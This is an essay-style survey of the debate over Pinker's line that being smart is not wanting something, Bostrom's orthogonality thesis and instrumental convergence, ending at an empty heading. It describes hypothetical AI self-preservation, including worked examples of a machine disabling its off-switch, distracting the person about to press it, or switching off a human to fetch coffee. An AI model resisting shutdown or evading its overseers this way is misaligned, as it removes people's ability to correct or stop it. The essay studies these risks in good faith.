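# Steven Pinker's "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" and the orthogonality thesis

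## What Pinker wrote in 2018 and what the orthogonality thesis says

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the things it pursues for their own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in 2012, and it has since served as a premise in the case for takeover risk, the risk that AI systems come to control the world against human wishes. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard and a prominent skeptic about that risk, draws reassurance from what looks like the same idea. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote, and so a very intelligent machine need not want to rule anyone. Critics replied that it need not care about anyone either. The dispute continued in Pinker's debates with the computer scientists Stuart Russell in 2020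 and Scott Aaronson in 2022, and then in open letters between him and the blogger Scott Alexander in autumn 2026.

### The argument about wanting

Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) argues that human life has been getting steadily better, and one chapter discusses catastrophes that might end this progress. Popular Science also published the part on AI as an article, *We’re told to fear robots*. In it, Pinker criticizes an argument by analogy, which holds that humans have used their greater intelligence to domesticate or exterminate other animals, so a future AI, which will be more intelligent than humans, will do the same to us. Pinker thinks this makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle.

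Pinker calls the mistake "a confusion of intelligence with motivation". He defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal". The definition doesn't specify the goal, so it has to come from somewhere else, and Pinker describes goals as "extraneous to the intelligence".

Pinker offers a historical explanation for why the most intelligent animals we know of have a record of conquest. Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, a competitive process, so in our species reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, more tightly in some people than in others. He argues that generalizing from humans to all intelligent systems mistakes a circuit in one primate's brain for the nature of intelligence. Engineers don't need to copy that circuit. Their machine "could just as easily" think like the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip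 *Li'l Abner*, blobby altruists who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat. Pinker concludes that no law of complex systems makes intelligent agents "turn into ruthless conquistadors".

Pinker makes two claims of different strength. The first is that intelligent agents *need not* become conquistadors, which follows from the definition of intelligence. The evolutionary story explains why people expect otherwise. The second is that engineers could *just as easily* end up with a shmoo. This is a claim about how hard different minds are to build, and neither the definition nor the evolutionary story is relevant to it. Pinker relies instead on the ordinary engineering practice of developing a technology step by step and testing it before use.

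Pinker had already used the sentence in November 2014, in a discussion on the website Edge.org. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied within days with *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), which quotes the passage in full. Pinker (2015) used the sentence again in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, a response to Edge's annual question. Both earlier versions blame "a parochial alpha-male psychology", and in 2015 Pinker found it telling that so few prophets of doom imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. In another adaptation of the book, for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, Pinker describes the error as "a confusion of intelligence with dominance". This diagnosis is narrower than the magazine's, which refers to motivation,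 because dominance is only one of the goals an agent could have.

### The argument about the dam and the paper clips

Pinker argues against two stories about dangerous AI. In the older one, robots have a will to power. In the newer one, the machine has no ambitions of its own but pursues a goal that people give it, relentlessly and literally, even when this harms things they forgot to mention. Pinker compares this with the stories of King Midas and the genie who grants three wishes. Like researchers, he calls it the value alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want and not a faulty statement or imitation of it. He gives the standard examples. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. One told to make paper clips turns all reachable matter into paper clips, including human bodies. One told to maximize happiness puts everybody on a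 dopamine drip or, if its designers used photographs of smiling faces to teach it what happiness is, tiles the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

Pinker's point about wanting does not apply to these stories, because none of them depends on a machine that craves power. He makes a separate argument against them, calling them "self-refuting". He says they require people gifted enough to design an omnipotent AI but moronic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He says they also require an AI that is brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains but would "wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

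Pinker's objection about the designers rests on an expectation about how engineers behave. In 2015 he had already called it bizarre to think that roboticists would leave out safeguards, which he thought required no more philosophy than those in food processors and table saws. His objection about the machine rests on what the word "intelligence" covers. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an add-on that engineers might forget to install; "it *is* intelligence". He says the same of working out what a speaker means in context, and adds that only in a television comedy like *Get Smart* does a robot respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it with a pistol.

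Like Pinker, Richard Loosemore thought such stories incoherent, and his 2014 paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* dismissed all of them on logical grounds. But Pinker's argument here relies on a broader definition of intelligence than his argument about wanting, which defined it only as skill at finding means. The broader definition also includes balancing goals against each other and reading other people's intentions. Critics later objected that Pinker cannot consistently use both definitions.

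### Bostrom's thesis

Two lines are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, so moving along one doesn't change your position on the other. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible artificial agent. The thesis is that they are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Bostrom's deliberately silly examples are AIs whose one fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi forever, or to maximize the number of paper clips. Such an agent could have any level of intelligence. It could even be a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom repeats the thesis in nearly the same words in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on page 107 according to *Superintelligence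 9*, a set of notes for an online reading group.

The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes this from rationality in any richer sense, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. He will always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. This man may be irrational, but he could be flawless at planning around his odd preference, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom treats moral truth in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts that nobody can fully grasp without being moved to act on them, an agent might be superb at means-ends reasoning and still lack the faculty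 needed to grasp them.

The objection that the orthogonality thesis is true by definition has some merit. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on a philosophy blog, states the thesis as a conditional: if intelligence is sophisticated means-end reasoning, then it doesn't guarantee wisdom or benevolence. Someone could instead define intelligence to include wisdom. Bostrom uses the narrower definition because he wants to know what different systems would do, and a system can greatly influence the world without meeting any richer standard of reason.

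The thesis has a few modest qualifications. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal counts as the agent's own only if it connects with the machinery that makes the agent's decisions. And a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long. A footnote adds the more important limit that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, such as one that respects human beings.

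### The root in Hume

Bostrom compares the thesis with David Hume's account of motivation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and he concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Reasoning, he says, deals either with abstract relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or with causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Knowing that one thing causes another doesn't move us either if we are indifferent to both. The prospect of pain or pleasure gives us the impulse to act, and reason directs that impulse.

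Hume then asks when a passion can be unreasonable, and finds only two cases. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead us to pick means that will not achieve the end. He thinks a passion without such errors cannot be judged reasonable or unreasonable. He writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. In a less often quoted example, he says it is also not contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness.

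The distinction between final and instrumental goals appears in the same few pages. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. Hume observes that his willing of an action as a means to some good is "only secondary", and that it lapses once he discovers that the means does not work. The merchant's total is an instrumental goal. Bostrom gives the example of a completed tax return. Hardly anybody has a drive to fill one out, and people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with the things they care about.

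Writers disagree about how much of the modern thesis is Hume's. Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* treats it as Hume's position under a new name. But Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, reports that many Hume scholars deny that he held the purely instrumental view of reason that readers find in this part of the *Treatise*. Bostrom takes support from Hume but does not depend on him. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

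### How far the two claims coincide

Pinker and Bostrom define intelligence in nearly the same way, as skill in finding means to ends. Both also think people go wrong about AI by reading human motives into machines. Bostrom opens his paper with a warning against this and borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Pulp magazine covers used to show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a creature with a different evolutionary history would be attracted to human women. Bostrom adds that an alien, having evolved, might at least care about food, injury or its standing in a group, while an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

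Pinker and Bostrom apply the same premise to different goals. The premise is that an agent's intelligence does not imply that it wants any particular goal. If the goal is ruling over humans, this gives Pinker's conclusion about conquistadors. If the goal is keeping humans safe, it follows equally well that intelligence does not imply benevolence. In the 2018 passage Pinker draws only the first conclusion. Bostrom stresses the second, and warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have the traits people associate with wisdom, such as concern for others or indifference to possessions. Russell likewise uses the thesis against the notion that a sufficiently intelligent system will develop the "right" goals by itself. He remarks that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses that are divisible by 17. A more recent restatement, *Will artificial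 agents pursue power by default?* (2025), includes "an intrinsic aversion to power" among the things that intelligence does not guarantee. Hume's two examples already covered both cases, with one man who would let the world burn to save his finger and another who, much like Pinker's shmoos, would ruin himself for a stranger.

Bostrom's claim is stronger than Pinker's. Pinker says that intelligence implies no particular goal, while Bostrom says that it is compatible with almost every goal. If every possible superintelligence had to be either a conquistador or a shmoo, Pinker's sentence would still be true, but Bostrom's thesis would be false. On either view, though, intelligence alone doesn't make a machine benevolent, so someone has to give it good goals. Pinker expects engineers to do this as a matter of course. Bostrom thinks that a machine with a simple goal, like calculating pi, is probably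 easier to build than one that values human welfare. They disagree about how hard it is to give a machine good goals, and neither Pinker's sentence nor Bostrom's thesis helps settle that question.

A skeptic about takeover can also reject the shared premise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", since what an organism learns depends on what it needs in order to survive and flourish. Pinker would grant much of this about animals, as it is close to his own remark about the bundle. But he treats the bundle as an accident of our origins, while *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* treats it as a feature of evolved intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about every agent that could exist, and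 facts about organisms do not by themselves show that a designed system must have the same bundle.

MIRI had noticed the overlap in 2014, when its reply to the Edge discussion welcomed Pinker's agreement with the orthogonality thesis, which it paraphrased as the claim that "intelligence and goals are orthogonal to each other". This paraphrase omits the word "final". Bostrom's thesis is about final goals, and he paired it with a second claim, instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would share some of their subgoals. "Amassing resources", which Pinker lists among the goals that natural selection gave human beings, is one of the subgoals Bostrom has in mind.

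## The critics' case, 2018 to 2019

One reply to *Enlightenment Now* accepts Pinker's premise and turns it against his conclusion. It treats "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" as a concession to the other side, so "the concession argument" is a fair name for it. It has four steps:

1. An agent's intelligence does not settle what it wants.
2. So making a machine more intelligent does not guarantee that it will have good goals.
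3. So whether a very capable machine is safe depends on which goals it has.
4. So Pinker's premise cannot, by itself, dismiss takeover risk.

The argument leaves open whether a takeover is likely. Its conclusion is only that Pinker needs some other reason to think it isn't. The argument also assumes that a machine with bad goals would be powerful enough to do great harm. Pinker disputes this too, but for reasons unrelated to what the machine would want.

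### Aaronson's version

MIRI pointed out the shared premise in 2014. When the book came out, Aaronson used it against Pinker in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*. The review is mostly admiring, and Aaronson strongly disagrees with people who call AI value alignment the most pressing problem facing humanity, because he thinks more ordinary dangers are much more imminent. But he finds a tension in the passage on AI. Pinker describes intelligence as a bundle of special-purpose tools with no built-in connection to motivation. If that's right, Aaronson asks, why couldn't vast intelligence serve goals that look insane to us? People have often used great intelligence for base or bizarre ends. This is in substance the concession argument, although Aaronson never mentions the orthogonality thesis or says that Pinker has conceded anything.

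Pinker's claim that being smart is not the same as wanting something is in tension with his answer to the paper clip story, where he says that balancing conflicting goals and grasping what people mean are part of intelligence. Pinker could reply that these are skills like any other, so his definition of intelligence hasn't changed. But a machine with only one goal has nothing to balance it against, and a machine that understands exactly what its owner meant still needs a goal that gives it a reason to act on that understanding.

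Russell makes a similar point against the roboticist Rodney Brooks in his 2019 article. Brooks thinks no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replies that the machine may understand them perfectly well but won't treat them as problems if its objective leaves them out.

There is also a little evidence that an AI system can be very skilled at a task and still lack common sense about it. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, describes an AI system that became superhuman at Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. Apparently it never learned that a box in a corner stays there forever, which every human player quickly sees. Sokoban is a far smaller task than running the world, and Häggström claims only that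 nobody has given a clear argument why the same thing couldn't happen with a bigger task.

Philosophers have also argued that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. According to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), a machine would need general intelligence to take over, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to an end. Häggström defended the standard case against them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). In a 2016 blog post, he had explained why a machine that can reflect on its goals need not improve them. A machine that maximizes paper clips would judge a switch to promoting human welfare by its current goal, and would reject the switch because it would produce fewer paper clips. Häggström allows that an undiscovered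 principle might override this reasoning.

A few months before the book appeared, Häggström had criticized an argument much like Pinker's remark about shmoos. Michael Shermer, the editor of *Skeptic*, had quoted Pinker's suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines", called this equally possible, and concluded that the fears were unfounded. Häggström answered that describing a harmless outcome as equally possible doesn't show that the dangerous one won't happen. Pinker's claim that engineers "could just as easily" build a shmoo has the same weakness, since taken literally it makes a conquistador as likely as a shmoo.

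### Dangerous subgoals from harmless goals

Russell answers Pinker directly with a different argument, instrumental convergence, which is Bostrom's claim about shared subgoals. He quotes Pinker's complaint that stories about dangerous AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell replies that even if engineers leave out any desire to survive, gather resources or take over the world, the machine will have these desires as subgoals of whatever objective it does have, "and regardless of its gender". He discusses the orthogonality thesis separately and doesn't say that Pinker concedes it.

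If Russell is right, Pinker's evolutionary argument is less reassuring than it looks. Natural selection may well explain why some humans enjoy dominating rivals for its own sake, but a machine could resist interference without enjoying domination, because interference would hinder almost any job it had been given.

Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 if it finishes an errand and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first, so its expected reward, the average over many attempts, is 0.90. The machine can disable the switch before it starts, which cuts the chance of an interruption to 1% and raises the expected reward to 0.99. A machine that maximizes expected reward will therefore disable the switch, even though it gets no reward for merely staying on.

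Now suppose the designers subtract 0.2 whenever the machine disables the switch. Disabling it then yields 0.79, which is less than the 0.90 from leaving it alone, so the machine leaves it alone. Any penalty above 0.09 would have this effect. But if the chance that someone will switch the machine off rises to 40%, leaving the switch alone yields only 0.60, and disabling it for 0.79 becomes the better choice again. The penalty also applies only to disabling the switch, so the machine can distract the person who is about to press it without incurring the penalty.

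So the danger in this example depends on which goals the designers install, and a small change to the objective can remove or restore it. The same issue came up in autumn 2019, when Russell argued online with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing, much as Pinker does, that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

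Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance of an interruption, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button. LeCun accepted that a robot could acquire self-preservation as a subgoal, but he noted that the subgoal disappears once the coffee arrives. More importantly, he thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or to leave no way of adding new ones when something unforeseen goes wrong. He compared this to building cars without brakes. Zador added that pressing the button might be the best plan in Russell's toy problem but rarely would be in the real world, where humans can retaliate. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that there are too many caveats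 to add to the objective one by one.

LeCun and Russell then drew opposite lessons from Facebook's experience with maximizing clicks. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier, as an example of people changing an objective when it causes trouble. Russell took this as proof that capable engineers had put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system. Both are right about Facebook, which chose the wrong objective and later changed it. But Facebook's software had no means of stopping its engineers from changing it, so we can't infer from this case whether a correction would come in time with a machine that did.

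Instrumental convergence is an unproven theory about advanced AI. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström calls it the only framework available for predicting the goals of such systems, though a tentative one. He finds the criticisms he examines "far from conclusive" but strong enough to justify some caution about its predictions.

### What Pinker heard in Brussels

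According to Häggström, Pinker had heard the theory before his book came out. Both sat on a panel at a European Parliament workshop in Brussels on 19 October 2017, where Pinker also gave the main lecture. Häggström (2017), in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, writes that he sketched how self-preservation can emerge in a machine without anyone programming it. About 20 minutes later, Pinker asked why anyone would be so stupid as to program self-preservation at all costs into a machine. Häggström told the story again, more angrily, in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019).

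This is one participant's account of a debate in which he felt ignored. The Parliament's short summary, *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017), doesn't mention the exchange. It records Häggström's more general plea that even a small and poorly understood risk deserves attention if the consequences are grave enough. Pinker's book came out the following February and was probably almost finished by October, so its failure to discuss subgoals may mean little. The omission is harder to excuse in his 2019 essay on AI, which repeats the argument about wanting and still doesn't discuss them.

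Others were repeating the argument by then. In November 2018 the Swedish writer Johan Norberg used it in a short video, citing Pinker, and said that a designed system "wouldn't have any kind of motivation like that". Häggström replied that self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring hardware would help a machine achieve almost any final goal, and that these could lead to the rivalrous behavior Norberg had ruled out.

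### Torres and the quotations

The most detailed attack on the book's chapter about existential threats came from Émile P. Torres, who then published as Phil Torres. Torres (2018) goes through the text almost sentence by sentence in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, posted on the forum LessWrong. Much of the critique concerns Pinker's use of sources. For example, Pinker quotes Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Torres found that Pinker had taken the line from a magazine article that gave no source for it. Torres then wrote to Zencey, who replied that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context". Zencey believed that humanity does face an ecological catastrophe, and said the line had bedeviled him.

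Pinker answered in January 2019, after Torres had published a shorter version in *Salon*. He wrote that he had borrowed apt wording without claiming that the people he quoted agreed with him, and that Torres "misunderstands the nature of quotation". Häggström found this feeble, and wondered why such an eloquent writer would need other people's words if he didn't care what they meant by them. Pinker's defense is reasonable for a line like Zencey's, which is about the appeal of doomsday thinking, not whether doomsday is coming. But a reader could easily have misjudged Zencey's own position.

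The defense doesn't work in Russell's case. The book lists him among the experts publicly skeptical that AI threatens an existential catastrophe. When challenged, Pinker cited a 2015 piece in which Russell wrote that "there are reasons for optimism". As Häggström points out, that phrase introduces a list of things people could do to avert the danger. Russell made his position clear in a 2019 article, warning that AI research could well be catastrophic for the human race if it succeeds in its current form.

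Pinker's reply also returned to the paper clip machine, which, unlike the quarrel over quotations, bears on whether intelligence and goals are separate. He agreed that a system built only to make paper clips might "wreak havoc", and said this was why no one would ever build one. He added that an AI with a single goal would be artificial but not intelligent. That remark is hard to reconcile with his own definition of intelligence as skill in attaining a goal, which a system with only one goal could meet. In the rest of the reply, he accepts that safety depends on which goals a machine has, and trusts its builders to choose them sensibly.

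### The culture of safety

Pinker explained this trust more fully in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his 2019 essay for *Possible Minds*, a collection about the ideas of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He argues that people who predict technological disaster forget about norms and institutions. For example, technology now allows far more government surveillance than in the past, but he thinks differences in freedom of thought between countries and periods depend almost entirely on laws and norms. He expects the same of AI. Advanced societies have a "culture of safety", and deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He advises against building a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer".

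Russell replies that the culture of safety has produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming, so it is far from reliable. He also thinks Pinker misunderstands how it works, because such a culture consists of people who point out possible failures and look for ways to prevent them. Russell therefore considers it backwards for Pinker to use the culture of safety as a reason not to call attention to the risks of AI. He adds that the failure in AI is already visible. It is what he calls the standard model, in which people give machines a fixed objective to optimize but can't specify everything they care about.

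Pinker presents impressive accident figures and says that governments and engineers made technology safer by using "feedback from accident statistics". But this method requires accidents, and survivors to count them. The physicist Max Tegmark made this point in a January 2018 *Science* interview that Häggström quotes. Tegmark said that humanity's strategy is to learn from mistakes, and added, "When the end of the world is at stake, that is a terrible strategy."

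Pinker's answer is that no machine could end the world on its own. In the *Possible Minds* essay he writes that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". It would need people to build its processors, supply its power and connect it to the world, so there would be time to notice that something was wrong. This is a real objection to the concession argument, because it denies that bad goals would be enough for disaster. Aaronson had already replied to a similar passage in the book. He suggested that a mammoth might have reasoned that the new hairless apes were clever but small and weak, and that it would have been right for a while, because intelligence takes time to produce spears. Aaronson also doubts that we can trust programmers not to build dangerous things. He notes that people invented nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time,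 and that a dangerous AI would be easier to copy.

### Possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis supports the critics' case less than some of them suppose, because it claims only that bad combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post from about ten years after Bostrom's paper, warns against confusing this with two stronger claims. One is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The other, bolder still, is that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, and that a superintelligence would therefore almost certainly have goals incompatible with human existence. The name makes the confusion easy, since many people read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". In a small poll reported in the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one.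 In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible.

The post lists several reasons why capable machines might tend to have acceptable goals. The easiest way to build one might be to copy human brains, along with their motives. Companies might prefer to sell limited services rather than build agents with open-ended aims. Perhaps most important, nearly all developers want machines that are compatible with human life, and this may matter more than how hard the problem looks in theory. Pinker would agree with that. Bostrom's remark that simple goals are probably easier to build in supports the opposite conclusion, but it is also a claim about likelihood that needs evidence beyond the thesis.

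Instrumental convergence strengthens the critics' case somewhat, because it implies that a wide range of final goals, not just a few malicious ones, would lead to dangerous subgoals. But engineers don't choose goals at random from that range. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, puts the burden of proof on the optimists in a comment quoted in the post, asking why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without some specific reason to think we will. Pinker and LeCun would reply that engineers are aiming at it. Russell objects that engineers who use the standard model have to describe the target completely in advance, which nobody knows how to do.

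Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, moderated the 2019 exchange between LeCun and Russell. He thought the main question was whether people can solve this problem, and he considered success a reasonable hope but not a certainty. He suggested in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that part of the disagreement might be that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not.

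## Pinker's replies to Russell and Aaronson, 2020 to 2024

In June 2020 Pinker debated Russell on a podcast and brought up the orthogonality thesis himself. He accepted it, but called the name "just a fancy-schmancy way of referring to Hume's distinction" between goals and intelligence, according to the transcript in Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits...* (2020). Two years later, some online readers of his debate with Aaronson wondered whether he had ever come across the thesis, though he had already discussed it with Russell and considered it an old idea.

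Earlier in the conversation Pinker had said that the ability to reason doesn't by itself give anyone moral goals. But he then added that people who need to persuade others can't get away with saying that only their own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". So once our interests depend on how others treat us, argument leads us toward something like the Golden Rule. This may well be true of people, but a machine that could get what it wanted without anyone's cooperation wouldn't need to persuade anybody.

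### The iPhone and the bee

Pinker also discussed instrumental convergence, which he had not addressed in 2018 or 2019. He described it as the claim that any intelligent system must maximize its own survival "at all costs", since it can't achieve a goal if it doesn't exist. He called this fallacious and gave two counterexamples. The first was his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run out. A manufacturer could program a phone to whine and disobey as its power ran low, but nobody would buy it. The second was a bee, which dies after stinging someone because its barbed stinger tears loose. Natural selection has programmed it to protect the colony rather than itself.

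These examples show that self-preservation isn't part of the definition of a complex or intelligent system. But instrumental convergence is a claim about machines that make plans, and an iPhone doesn't make any. The bee fits the theory quite well, because an agent that values survival only as a means to some other goal should give up its life whenever that serves the goal better. The bee isn't a reassuring model either, since it dies attacking whatever threatens the colony, and a machine with as little concern for itself might still fight to protect its work.

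Pinker's remark about customers is a better argument. People won't buy machines that resist them, so companies have a good reason not to make any. But the argument works only if the resistance shows up before the sale. Russell didn't respond to either example. He said he knew of no serious thinker in the field who worried about a will to dominate. He also cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that a powerful optimizer with any finite list of goals will try to get more computing power and other resources.

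### One goal or many

Pinker again objected to the dam and paper clip stories, and to a newer one from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which a machine with the goal of curing cancer gives people tumors so it can experiment on them. He said that all these machines have a single goal, which isn't true even of stupid artifacts. Engineers want a car to get from A to B quickly, but they also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

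Russell called the difference between one goal and many "a complete red herring", because however many goals a machine has, they add up to a ranking of possible futures from better to worse. What matters is whether that ranking matches ours, and Russell thought it inevitably wouldn't, because people always leave things out when they list what they value. For example, nobody would think to list the color of the sky, but many people would be upset if someone turned it orange with pink stripes. A machine that optimizes what is on the list will typically push whatever is missing to extreme values, because this lets it do better on the rest.

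Suppose a city has 100 units of money to divide between hospitals, schools and parks, and its residents' welfare is √h + √s + √p, where h, s and p are the amounts spent on each. Welfare is highest, at 17.3, when the money is divided equally. If the city lets a machine set the budget but forgets to include parks in its goals, the machine maximizes √h + √s, so it spends 50 each on hospitals and schools and nothing on parks. Compared with an equal division, the machine's score rises from 11.5 to 14.1, while the residents' welfare falls from 17.3 to 14.1. Adding parks to the machine's goals would fix this, but the same thing could happen to anything else the city left out, such as libraries.

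So Russell is right that having several goals doesn't make a machine safe. But the machine in this example does harm only because parks compete for the same money and it controls the whole budget. A machine that could choose only bus routes would not harm the parks. Pinker made a similar point late in the debate, when he contrasted a machine that pursues a ranking of futures "by any means" with tools that solve specific problems.

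Before that, Pinker mostly repeated that the scare stories involve a single goal. Russell suggested that if Pinker thought the right goals were so easy to specify, he could write them out in his next paper for others to check for flaws. Russell also pointed out that nobody calls the philosopher G. E. Moore a naive idiot for objecting to the idea that morality consists of maximizing pleasure. He thought the same objection deserved respect when applied to a machine's objective.

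### Testing

Pinker also thought engineers should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell considered it optimistic to rely on testing for a machine more powerful than humans, since testing isn't fully reliable even for ordinary chips. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a bug in the division circuits (Russell remembered it as multiplication). Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have caught the bug. But a chip's specification only describes what happens inside the chip. To verify an advanced AI, engineers would have to know how the machine and the rest of the world will affect each other.

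Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything a machine might do, it is also too complicated for the machine to outsmart everyone as the stories describe. People react unpredictably, he argued, and a machine can learn about the physical world only by doing experiments, which take time.

This is Pinker's best reply, and it counts against stories in which a machine's plans work flawlessly. But testing is harder than causing harm, because the engineers have to rule out every serious failure, while the machine needs only one plan that works well enough. A plan can work without perfect foresight, as when a Go program beats the best human players without foreseeing the whole game.

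Russell's example of harm without omniscience was the fossil fuel industry. Borrowing an idea from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, he compared the industry to a profit-maximizing machine that has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker's explanation was simpler. He said that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage that fossil fuels do. But this comes close to Russell's point about omitted values, because companies have little reason to avoid damage that prices don't include.

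They disagreed less about the odds. Russell didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because he expected early warnings. Pinker thought even a small amount of worry could be misplaced. If any imaginable risk of extinction justified precautions, he said, we should also guard against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if we were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding the gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea.

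### What Pinker means by "intelligent"

Russell's sharpest objection was to Pinker's use of the word "intelligent". Pinker said that a machine pursuing one goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell thought he was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish. Russell said that there is no issue if we define the word that way, but that we still have to find out how to build such a machine.

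This is the most serious inconsistency in Pinker's position. If goals are separate from intelligence, then a machine that kills people in order to cure cancer has bad goals, but it could have any level of intelligence. The inconsistency is clearest in an interview on the podcast *Honestly*, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (2024), where Pinker says that wanting something and knowing how to get it are "two completely different things". Soon afterwards he says that a machine that eliminated cancer by eliminating humans would be an example of "artificial stupidity", because "bringing about multiple simultaneous goals is what intelligence is". By his first statement, the machine would be stupid only if someone had also given it the goal of keeping people alive.

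The best defense of Pinker is that understanding instructions is a skill. Someone who asks for a cure for cancer obviously doesn't want to be killed, and a machine that couldn't work this out would be bad at understanding language. Engineers could build a machine that has this skill and make it act on what people mean. They would still supply the goal from outside, as Hume's distinction requires, but they wouldn't have to list everything people care about, because the machine would be intelligent enough to work out the details.

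Pinker makes a similar point in a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He says a car is for doing what a human wants, so its brakes and steering wheel aren't added safety features. His argument is consistent if "intelligence" is short for "an AI system worth building". But then he is predicting that engineers will succeed in giving the system the right goal, and defining the word that way doesn't guarantee that they will.

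Russell's own proposal resembles this defense. He wants to build machines that treat human preferences as uncertain. But he admits that this could fail too, because preferences can change and a machine might satisfy people by changing what they want. He thinks social media algorithms already manipulate their users, even though the algorithms have no concept of human beings.

Joseph Walker, who hosted the conversation with Deutsch, asked Pinker whether we should worry about the most incompetent developers rather than the typical ones, especially if companies cut corners to win a race. Pinker replied that building sophisticated systems takes large networks of people, who work under the ordinary constraints of any institution. He said a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat all the tech companies and the government. This is a good answer to the worry about lone developers, but it doesn't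 address the race, since large companies can cut corners too.

### Two senses of intelligence

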